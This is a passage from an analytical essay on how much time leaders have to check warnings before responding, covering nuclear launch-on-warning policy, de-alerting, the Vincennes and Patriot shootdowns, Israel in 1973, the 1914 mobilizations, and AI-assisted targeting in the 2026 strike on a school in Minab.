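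### Waiting until after impact

A standing rule could loosen the timetable a great deal. The argument for one is this:

1. The rule forbids launching on an AI's warning alone.
2. If nothing else confirms the warning, the leader waits to see whether anything explodes.
3. Enough nuclear forces survive to retaliate.
4. Someone with the authority to order retaliation also survives, along with the links that carry the order.

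The leader then has hours instead of minutes to decide. In the earlier example of submarines that could last six hours, the President had 341 minutes.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what "alone" means. If an AI has merged the satellite and radar reports, they count as one source, so the rule would have to require separate evidence, such as the radar crew's own display. Waiting for that would take a few minutes and might still end in a launch before impact, while a rule meant to add hours would have to require an explosion first.

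The last two premises are the doubtful ones. In a 2018 article for the Arms Control Association, Blair wrote that American nuclear command, the silo missiles and the bombers in their normal peacetime posture were acutely vulnerable. If an attack destroyed the command system, a President who had waited would have lost the only chance to respond, and the rule would have left less time.

Specialists have proposed several ways to let a leader wait, and most of them predate AI warning aids.

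| Proposal | What it changes | Could missiles still launch before impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable command | The leader can retaliate after an attack, so there is less reason to hurry | Yes |
| De-alerting | Missiles take much longer to launch | No |
| Decide under attack | The President can order a response hours ahead and cancel it | Yes |
| Ending launch on warning | Nobody may launch until something explodes | Only by breaking the rule |
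| Removing silo missiles | The state gives up weapons that an attack could destroy | Yes, from submarines |

### Removing the reasons to launch early

Ford divides nuclear dangers into two types. Type A is deliberate use, when a government decides that attacking would be less bad than holding back. His example of such a decision is Japan's attack on the American fleet in 1941. Japanese leaders knew the attack might start a long war they could not win, but thought that an economic blockade would certainly defeat them otherwise. Type B is inadvertent use, through a false alarm or an accident.

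Many measures that reduce one type of danger increase the other. Missiles that can launch within minutes reduce Type A danger by making a surprise attack look pointless, but they increase Type B danger by letting a leader launch on a false alarm. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues wanted further analysis of deliberate war before anyone adopted the measures that lowered the risk in their model.

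People who worry most about false alarms have usually proposed taking missiles off alert. Ford thinks they should concentrate on decision time instead, because a missile that is ready to fire is a serious concern only if the leader has very little time and a strong reason to launch it. He would leave the missiles ready but remove that reason, since a President who is sure of being able to retaliate tomorrow has much less need to launch in the next ten minutes.

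One of his remedies is missile defense. If a few missiles seem to be coming, the defender can try to shoot them down and find out afterwards whether they were real. Firing an interceptor at a missile that doesn't exist does little harm, unless a rival mistakes the interceptor for an attacking missile.

A limited defense would have suited the alarms of 1983 and 1995, which involved only a few missiles or a single rocket, but not the 1979 alarm, when NORAD's screens showed hundreds of missiles. Ford accepts this limit, and also that a country with a nearly perfect defense might be tempted to attack a country without one.

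His other remedy, survivable command, addresses Blair's objection. Blair estimated that by the early 1970s, at least twice as many U.S. weapons would survive an attack as anyone could still control. In 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger admitted that earlier planning had overlooked the problem. Engineers had tried to design Sanguine, a network of buried antennas that could reach submarines during a nuclear war. The government canceled it because, as the Soviet Union put more warheads on its missiles, any such network seemed unlikely to survive a full attack.

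By 2010, Ford thought smaller arsenals had made it easier for a President to wait out an attack. The American war plan had reportedly covered about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 and 2,500 ten years later. The New START treaty was about to limit the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. With fewer warheads to withstand, command posts and their communications links might last long enough for the President to wait.

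This reasoning is weaker now that New START has expired. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* recommends that the United States be able to deploy roughly 2,400 warheads, about 55 percent more than the treaty allowed. If Russia expanded as much, it could aim hundreds more warheads at American command posts.

The United States practices using its backups. In September 2026, a crew aboard a Navy aircraft sent test commands to missile silos in Montana, as they would if the ground control centers were out of action, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*. The test is good evidence that the link works in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that the aircraft would be in the air and the link intact after hundreds of nuclear explosions.

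### De-alerting and the race to undo it

De-alerting means deliberately making weapons slower to launch. A government could store warheads apart from their missiles, send submarines to sea without their missiles' guidance equipment, or flip a switch in each silo that blocks launch signals from outside. The aim is usually to make launching take longer than an enemy missile's flight, so that nobody can launch on warning.

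A short delay could be worse than none. In the long-range example, a switch that added three minutes would still let the leader launch on warning but would cut the time to decide from 15 minutes to 12. Only a delay of at least 15 minutes would rule out launching before impact and so remove the pressure to decide by then.

The Trump administration claimed in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that keeping some forces on alert maximizes decision time. By the same arithmetic, this is true for a President who intends to launch before impact, because forces that launch faster can be given the order later. McDonnell (2018) objects in *Prove It* that the Posture Review assumed a surprise attack was a serious danger and never compared it with the danger of a mistaken launch.

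Critics of de-alerting worry most about a crisis. Suppose country A needs six hours to make its missiles ready again and country B needs ten. If both start at once, A has four hours in which it can strike while B cannot fire its missiles in return. If A starts two hours before B notices, that period grows to six hours. Each country therefore has a reason to start early, and each may take the other's start as preparation for an attack.

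Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on acting before Russia finished mobilizing, so one country's mobilization practically meant war. Obama had promised in his campaign to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert," but his administration rejected de-alerting in 2010 because an enemy might attack before the missiles were ready again. Blair, perhaps the best-known advocate of de-alerting, concedes that rivals could be prone to "breakneck re-alerting" in a crisis.

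Inspections would not solve this, because each country would learn quickly when the other started making its missiles ready and would hurry to catch up. Without inspections, each would have a reason to keep a few missiles ready in secret. The most dangerous case may be one in which both cheat and each believes the other has not. One might then attack, thinking the other is defenseless, and be hit by missiles it did not know about.

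The race matters much less if both countries keep some submarines hidden and ready to fire. A would gain little from its four-hour lead if B's submarines could still destroy A's cities. De-alerting only the silo missiles is therefore much safer than de-alerting everything.

The United States and Russia took thousands of warheads off alert in 1991 without a race to restore them. Ford points out that most of these were weapons the two governments no longer wanted, and that both kept powerful forces on alert. The episode is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis in which neither country has any missiles ready.

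### An order that can be canceled

Winnefeld proposes a policy he calls "decide under attack," which would let the President wait without taking any forces off alert. During an alarm, the President could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any silo missiles that survived. If the alarm turned out to be false, the President would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the President, the forces would carry it out. A President who was certain of an attack could still launch at once.

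With a three-hour delay, the President in the submarine example would still have about two minutes to give the order, but officers could keep checking for nearly three hours afterward, while the order was pending. Falcone and colleagues apply this to their sergeant, who could report the machine's warning at once and then take the time to verify it.

The danger is that nobody may be able to cancel the order. Under Winnefeld's plan, a broken radio link would let the attack go ahead, whereas it would have stopped Eisenhower's Positive Control bombers, which needed a further order to attack. This could start a war by mistake only if a false warning and a presidential order were followed by either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the sudden incapacitation of a President with no successor at hand. Winnefeld thinks the odds of this combination are minuscule.

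A false alarm and a loss of communications are unlikely to happen together if they are independent, but an enemy could cause both. Falcone and colleagues describe an attacker who feeds false signals into several warning systems, waits for the President to order a response, and then cuts communications so that the order can't be canceled. They argue that the delay before launch would give people time to find another way to send the cancellation, and that other means of communication should still be working if there has been no real attack. However, a President might give an order more readily if it can be canceled. This could lead to more orders based on false alarms, though each would be less dangerous than an order to launch immediately.

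Some engineers have suggested canceling even later, by fitting missiles with devices that destroy them in flight on command. Soviet submarine missiles reportedly carried self-destruct devices in case they strayed off course. Ford notes that an enemy would try to hack the destruct signal. The enemy might also detect the launch and fire back before the missiles blew up. Canceling while the missiles are still in their tubes is safer.

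### Whether launching on warning deters an attack

Ford and Winnefeld would both let a President keep the ability to launch on warning, an option officially called "launch under attack" in the United States. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that the United States should give it up. They reason that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so being able to launch early makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false.

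This assumes that enough weapons would survive an attack. Montoya and Kemp ran 10,000 simulations of each of four possible Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles. About 205 missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles. Montoya and Kemp assumed that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion disrupted other incoming warheads, so more silo missiles would probably survive a real attack. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

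They then estimated that 300 of the 400 missiles would be needed to hit Russia's missile silos and its mobile-missile, bomber and submarine bases, leaving 100 for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, those silos and bases would no longer be worth hitting because Russia would have used the weapons kept there. The 102 surviving missiles could then hit the targets assigned to the other 100.

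The comparison is less convincing for a smaller attack. If Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, it would use 400 of the nearly 1,400 warheads it would use in an all-out attack and keep almost 1,000. The United States would have 205 missiles left, with 100 for other targets and only 105 for the remaining Russian forces. It would need its submarines to make up the difference.

Adam Lowther and Derek Williams, a bomber officer, replied in War on the Rocks with *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. Lowther had previously proposed an automated American response with McGiffin. He and Williams say the option is meant more to deter an attack than to save the missiles, because Russian leaders have less reason to attack the silos if they cannot be sure the missiles will still be there when the warheads arrive.

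They also warn that if the missiles were off alert, Russia could attack in waves, using satellites to find the surviving silos before firing again. The simulations suggest that if a second wave of 205 warheads were as effective as the first 400, about 105 missiles would survive. The two waves would use 605 warheads in total, while the all-out attack used more than twice as many for about the same result. The second wave might be less effective, though, since Russia would presumably fire its most accurate weapons first.

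But an attack in waves works only if the surviving missiles cannot launch between one wave and the next. Missiles that are ready to fire could be on their way minutes after the first explosions. So the argument is stronger against de-alerting than against a rule that keeps the missiles ready but forbids launching before the first explosions, against which it is weak. Lowther and Williams say that only de-alerting would demonstrate that the option to launch earlier was gone. That may be true, but the rule would prevent mistaken launches even if Moscow did not believe in it.

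Their claim that other forces are vulnerable is stronger. A surprise attack could destroy submarines in port and the bombers, which have not been on nuclear alert since 1991. Conventional cruise missiles might also disable radars and command centers, and even a hundred surviving silo missiles are useless if nobody can order them to launch.

Both sides in this debate compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in the one before it. Lowther and Williams point out that in every past error, another layer caught what one had missed. Falcone and colleagues reply that the pressure to launch early gives people a reason to trust the warning system too much, which can line up the holes. The past alarms fit both accounts because the layers worked but were never tested with a launch order minutes away.

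It is also unclear how much the option to launch on warning deters an enemy. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist whom Ford quotes, thought an enemy might doubt that a President would launch on a warning that could be a mistake. He suspected that such schemes were often a façade in which "the buttons are not really connected."

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the option to launch under attack but said that the United States does not rely on it for a credible response. Mediafax's *SUA dezvoltă o nouă strategie nucleară*, a Romanian summary of an NBC News report, says the Pentagon is now drafting a new nuclear strategy that will not take any option away from the President.

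Lin mentions, without endorsing it, the more drastic solution of getting rid of silo missiles so that a country could not launch them on a false warning. General James Mattis once argued that they were unnecessary because nobody could find American submarines. Winnefeld would keep silo missiles because they launch fastest and would be a backup if a technical fault disabled the other missiles or warheads. Removing them would also leave an attacker with hundreds fewer targets and make the country depend heavily on its submarines staying hidden. If AI made submarines easy to find, the President could face more pressure to decide quickly than before.

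### Restraint that a rival can see

A government might gain time by calming its rival as well as by protecting its own forces. This argument has four premises:

1. A government promises publicly that it will not launch on an AI's warning alone.
2. Its rival believes the promise.
3. The rival is then less afraid of a mistaken attack and less inclined to launch on weak evidence.
4. The government has less to fear in return, so both can take longer over an alarm.

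Governments have reassured each other in this way before, without having to inspect a computer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials used a 24-hour communications center to tell Russia that the sudden U.S. security alert was not aimed at Russia. In 1962, American experts told their Soviet counterparts how the United States tried to prevent accidental nuclear use. Ford writes that, by some accounts, this helped persuade Moscow to improve its own safeguards.

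Lin thinks the second premise fails here. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but they cannot detect software. Even an on-site inspector would have to read the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could easily disguise its purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable." A country that signed one would also give up useful technology in return for a promise it could not check.

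A promise to wait is harder still to verify, because it concerns what a President would do in an emergency. A rival can observe whether a country is building submarines and buried command posts, which would make waiting easier, but not whether the President would use the extra time. Even force movements are not always detected. American intelligence apparently missed some Soviet nuclear alerts during the Cold War.

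Sharing data might work better than inspecting software. In 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a joint center for exchanging warning data on missile launches, but disputes over legal liability and other matters held it up. A plan for joint warning satellites had collapsed by 2004. Such projects would give each country a second source for checking its own AI. But some of the data would come from the country suspected of attacking, so officers would trust it least in a crisis.

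Some restraint is worthwhile even if the rival does not believe in it. Lin distinguishes the danger of a rival's AI, which a country cannot control, from the danger of its own AI, which it can limit by itself. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush made a similar argument about alert levels. According to Montoya and Kemp, he said the United States should reduce them without waiting for Russia because doing so was in its own interest.

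In the earlier illustration of mutual fear, each government's chance of attacking rose from 5 percent to 25 percent. Suppose a standing rule against launching on an AI's warning lowers A's starting chance from 5 percent to 3. If B doesn't believe in the rule, B stays at 25 percent and A falls to 23. If B believes in it, A falls to about 19 percent and B to about 21. The rule makes A less likely to attack by mistake in either case, but it makes B less likely to attack only if B believes in it.

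If a rival's AI can find a country's submarines or mobile launchers, restraint that the rival does not match will not protect them. The country needs forces that are harder to find, and until it has them, a rule that makes it wait could leave it with no chance to respond.

### The conditions that decide the effect

Any one condition can cancel the benefit of another. A check that runs while officers brief the President adds no delay, but it doesn't lengthen the time to respond if it relies on the same data as the AI. The table shows the effect of each condition when the others are favorable enough for it to matter.

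| Condition | Predicted effect on decision time |
|---|---|
| The deadline is fixed before impact | A two-minute check can cost the leader two minutes, which may be all there is |
| The deadline can move past impact | The leader can gain hours, and two minutes hardly matter |
| Officers finish the check before calling the leader | Decision time falls by the length of the check, minus any time they would have spent waiting anyway |
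| Officers check during the briefing, or after an order that can be canceled | No loss, if they finish before the briefing ends or the order takes effect |
| The check uses evidence independent of the AI | A false alarm can end before the deadline; a real one costs at most the length of the check |
| The check uses evidence that the AI shares | The check can use up time with little chance of exposing a false alarm |
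| Forces, leaders and communications can survive an attack | A rule that requires waiting for an explosion adds hours |
| Forces, leaders or communications are vulnerable | The same rule may add no time and cost the leader the chance to respond |

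## Conventional forces: decisions in seconds, hours and days

A ship's captain watching an aircraft approach may have about as little time to decide as a President warned of a submarine missile, while a government watching an army gather at its border may have weeks. A single mistake with conventional weapons does less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. If a navy shoots down an airliner, the passengers' deaths can't be undone, but the navy can find the cause and change its procedures before the next alarm. A country can sometimes recover even from responding too late. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands on April 2, 1982, and Britain retook them by mid-June, though about 900 people died in the war.

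### When the attacker's progress sets the deadline

The Argentine landing was a fait accompli, a quick seizure of a limited objective that forces the defender to either accept the loss or fight a larger war to reverse it. An attacker who expects the defender to accept the loss has little reason to fear forces that would arrive a month later. Conventional deterrence therefore often depends on responding before the attacker has taken its objective. In the time budget, L ends when the attacker takes the objective, and most of x is the time it takes to move troops.

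David Shlapak and Michael Johnson of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, ran war games of a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016), they reported that Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals within 60 hours. If a NATO brigade needs 48 hours to get there, 12 hours remain to detect the invasion, assess it and decide, and a six-hour review of the warning would use half of them. The review would matter much less for a brigade already in Estonia, which can start fighting at once, and would make no difference for one that needs five days, which will be late anyway.

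Shlapak and Johnson thought that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armored, could prevent a rapid defeat if they were in place when the fighting began. Like putting missiles on submarines, this would give leaders more time to decide rather than make them decide faster. Software could also give them more time by detecting preparations for an attack earlier. An extra day of warning would be enough to complete the six-hour review four times.

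### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

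The ship's computers had the right data. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but that the crew concluded it was diving toward them at the speed of a fighter. They also reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the data tapes show the plane transmitting a civilian code throughout.

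A further check could have taken ten seconds. The airliner had climbed past 13,000 feet in about seven minutes, so a second altitude reading ten seconds after the first would have been roughly 300 feet higher, whereas an attacking plane would be expected to descend. At about 360 knots, the plane would have come one nautical mile closer in that time. Rogers probably had time for that. He had first intended to fire at 20 nautical miles and then let the plane come to about half that distance, which took more than a minute and a half. But during that delay the same people repeated the same misreading to him, so he got no new evidence.

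Even a careful officer might have checked the wrong plane. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* reproduces an account in which Rogers asked about the contact by its old track number, 4474. The computer had given the airliner a new number and assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending toward its carrier far away. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet. If this account is right, asking again would have brought the same answer, and only pointing to the plane on the radar screen would have revealed the mistake.

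The crew could also have radioed another ship, which might have taken 15 or 20 seconds. The frigate *Sides* was nearby with the same information, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* says a nearby ship interpreted it correctly. However, the *Sides* identified the plane as non-hostile only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, so its officers might still have been unsure if the call had come a minute earlier.

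Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. So Rogers treated an unidentified plane as hostile until something showed otherwise. He had reason to, because the year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the crew failed to defend the ship. A captain who remembered that attack would see taking time to check as a risk to his ship.

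### A missile that was an airplane

The Patriot crews who shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq believed their computer when it was wrong. This was nearly the opposite of the mistake made by the *Vincennes* crew, who would have done better to believe theirs. Neither system used machine learning. Patriot classified objects by comparing their speed and path with programmed rules.

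On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, so the Patriot crew thought it was heading for them. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that the classification rules were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, whether or not Iraq had them.

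The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore have checked the classification by watching the screen for part of the minute. If the missile had been real, waiting too long could have killed them. They might have reduced that risk by switching off the radar, since an anti-radiation missile has trouble finding a radar that has stopped transmitting. But while the radar was off, the troops the battery protected would have been open to other missiles.

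A radio call would have been harder, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew could reach their headquarters only through another battery. With a direct link, they could have asked whether any friendly aircraft were returning along that route.

On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers ordered the launchers brought to "ready" as a preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A call to air controllers, who knew that friendly jets were in the area, would have given the crew a reason to doubt the report. Switching the battery to manual mode first would have taken perhaps a few seconds and kept it from firing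 automatically.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, Patriot was likely to hit a friendly aircraft even if it misclassified them very rarely. The board also noted that the crews had trained to trust the software. That trust makes sense during a missile barrage, when people cannot handle each missile individually, but much less when most of what crosses the screen is friendly.

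Rechecking sensor data would not help against an attack the sensors miss. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that soldiers had been sheltering since 7 a.m. and heard an "all clear" at about 9:38. The drone struck about 20 minutes later, and no radar had detected it. Rechecking the radar display for those 20 minutes would have revealed nothing. Staying in the bunkers would have saved lives, but the soldiers could not have stayed there for the whole war.

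### A thousand targets in a day

Staff have far more time to choose targets for an air campaign, and American staff used AI to make the process much shorter. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaces eight or nine separate systems. It can also recommend which unit should attack a target and with what weapon.

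Claude, Anthropic's language model, became part of Maven in late 2024. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets ranked by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Both accounts could be true if Claude sorts and summarizes targets that intelligence agencies have already put in a database, which would fit what officials have said about the Minab school.

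American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, or at least one every 86 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

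Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans still had final authority over what to attack and when (New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part in targeting. Many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data behind a target, according to the New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). These accounts don't establish how long anyone spent on a particular target. In March, lawmakers were already asking whether a person had verified the target at Minab (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

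### The school at Minab

On February 28, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch.

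The American target database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. At least one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

So the mistake began in an old record, not in the AI's own analysis. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Officials who later described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg did blame AI in part. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

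It is not clear why the staff expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. The company has since added a feature that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work says the feature has already found some anomalies. If the earlier version lacked this feature, the staff were relying on a check that nobody was doing.

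Officials may also have ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency." This is hard to reconcile with staff expecting an alert that never came, unless the alerts were in a different program or reached different people. In either case, the failure was partly one of review, and a machine's alert is useful only if someone has the time and the duty to act on it.

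Another review had nearly disappeared after Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. Such reviews, which included mapping the civilians around a target, were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials could not say whether one would have raised questions about the school.

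Checking targets for signs of civilian use might have taken little time. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a target's label with a recent satellite image, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. At Minab, the analyst would have had a good chance of noticing a playground. Hidden civilian uses would take longer to find, and checking every target as carefully as a disputed one could take weeks.

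The United States also had more control over the deadline than Rogers did, because it chose when to start the war. Officials wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, so some targets had to be hit on the first day, but a building can usually wait until the second unless an important person is in it. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to United Nations investigators, the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials Bloomberg cited described an outdated label and did not mention a commander.

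The UN investigators concluded that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon's findings are still known mainly through unnamed officials. Egypt Independent reports that independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that in October Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the elections, and it does not seem to have come out since.

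A slower process would not necessarily have spared the school. The wrong label survived for about nine years, nearly all of them in peacetime, when nobody was in a hurry. Maven saved hours of staff work just before the war, and commanders could have spent some of those hours comparing the label with satellite images. According to the officials, they instead used the speed to prepare a very large attack.

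### Israel's forty-eight hours

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and its defense plans relied on at least 48 hours' warning to call them up, so the government would have had to order a full mobilization by about 2 p.m. on October 4 to have them ready in time.

The best evidence came after that. On the night of October 4, Israeli officials learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating the families of its advisers from Egypt and Syria. Aerial photographs taken that day showed an unusually large Egyptian force along the Suez Canal, but analysts did not interpret them until that night. The clearest warning came before dawn on October 6, when the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported from London that a well-placed Egyptian source expected war that day.

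That left about ten hours. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted a large mobilization and a preemptive air strike, while the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted to call up far fewer troops. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilization shortly after nine and refused the strike, partly because she did not want the United States to think Israel had started the war. The discussion had used about half of the ten hours. But even if Meir had given the order at four in the morning, the army would have had 38 hours less than its plans required.

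Most of the lost time had gone to reviewing ambiguous signs in the days before. Military intelligence knew about the troops but thought they were there for an exercise. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israeli air bases. In May they had resisted an alarm that led Israel to take expensive precautions. No war came, and apparently having been right made them more confident in October.

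Israel's leaders also wrongly believed that one of their checks was running. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph writes that military intelligence had special listening devices in Egypt that could have warned of war. Elazar thought they were on and was reassured when they picked up nothing, but the head of military intelligence had not put them into full operation. A leader who waits for the result of a check that nobody is carrying out can be worse off than one who has no check.

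An AI decision aid could have merged the photographs, the evacuation and the troop reports faster than the analysts did, perhaps avoiding the overnight delay on October 4. But it might have produced the same assessment, because Egypt had held many exercises near the canal without attacking, and training data from those exercises would have statistically supported a prediction of another one. The analysts' main mistake was misjudging what Egypt's president was willing to risk, which the photographs could not show.

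Israel did take one useful precaution. In the ten days before the war, it more than doubled the number of tanks on the Golan Heights, on the Syrian front, by moving regular armored units there. These tanks held much of the line until the first reservists arrived. Israel could have withdrawn the added units if no attack had come.

### Timetables in July 1914

Israel waited too long to mobilize in 1973, but in 1914 governments mobilized so fast that diplomats had almost no time left. After the heir to its throne was murdered on June 28, Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and took nearly four weeks to prepare an ultimatum. It then gave Serbia 48 hours to answer and declared war on July 28.

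Russia wanted to support Serbia without fighting Germany, so Tsar Nicholas II considered mobilizing only the districts facing Austria, which might have left time for talks. His generals pointed out that the army had no proper plan for this, and warned that a partial mobilization would wreck the timetable for a full one. On July 29, Nicholas approved a general mobilization, canceled it that evening after a telegram from the German Emperor, and approved it again the next afternoon.

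Germany's plan made Russia's decision to mobilize much more dangerous. The German army expected to need about six weeks to defeat France before turning east, so each day of Russian mobilization reduced Germany's head start. The plan also called for seizing the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilizing. On July 31, Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilizing, and it declared war the following evening.

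There had been time to try something else, because Austria-Hungary's army was not ready to invade Serbia until August 12, two weeks after the declaration of war. Both the German Emperor and the British foreign secretary suggested that the Austrians occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and then negotiate. But the idea needed a week of talks, and mobilization timetables were measured in days.

Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that they turned a crisis into a war that nobody had planned. Marc Trachtenberg later replied that the leaders generally understood that mobilizing would mean war, and decided to do it anyway. Trachtenberg's view is more convincing about the last days of July, since Nicholas hesitated because he knew what the order meant. But even leaders who choose war knowingly might choose differently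 with another week. A faster assessment would not have given them that week, because they already knew that Russia was mobilizing; they needed plans that they could halt halfway.

### Steps that let checking continue

An early step gives officers time to check a warning if it completes part of the response without committing the government to the rest. Suppose a brigade needs 48 hours to reach the front, including 18 to load its equipment. If the commander starts loading at the first ambiguous warning, the final order can come 18 hours later and the brigade will still arrive on time. That leaves enough time for a ten-hour check. If the warning proves false, the soldiers unload, having lost some sleep, and the government has spent some money.

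Other steps postpone the deadline by protecting the forces. Aircraft parked in rows at one base may have to take off before the first missiles land. If they are dispersed among a dozen airfields, most can wait until afterwards, which gives the commander minutes or hours to find out whether the attack is real.

| Early step | How it makes room for a check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a radar | A missile aimed at it may miss | The battery cannot see other attacks |
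| Bringing launchers to ready | Saves seconds when the order comes | In automatic mode, the battery may fire |
| Dispersing aircraft | Fewer are lost if the commander waits | An enemy may take it as preparation to attack |
| Moving regular units forward | They can hold the line while reserves gather | Other borders have fewer defenders |
| Calling up some reservists | Shortens the full mobilization | Repeated call-ups are expensive, and people stop believing the warnings |
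| General mobilization, as in 1914 | Makes almost no room, since rivals respond at once | Stopping halfway leaves the army in disorder |

How easily a government can reverse a step therefore depends on its plans and on how its rival reacts. It can improve the plans in peacetime by preparing a partial mobilization and practicing how to stop it. It has less control over the rival's reaction. Russia began quiet preparations on July 26, 1914, before any public order to mobilize, and German reports of them added to the alarm in Berlin. In 1973, Meir had to consider that even a defensive mobilization might look like the start of an Israeli attack. Moving units away from the border, or announcing that they will stay behind it, can reduce this danger but also makes them slower to respond.

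How often a government can repeat a step also matters. The arithmetic that justified starting the bombers' engines would also justify a call-up whenever the chance of an attack is above 2 percent, if the call-up would prevent a loss 50 times as large as the burden it imposes. But a government that followed this rule would mobilize needlessly up to 49 times out of 50, and reservists with jobs and families would not put up with that for long. An AI aid that produces many uncertain warnings is easier to use if the first response to each one causes little disruption, such as loading trucks or canceling leave.

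### When a conventional strike starts a nuclear clock

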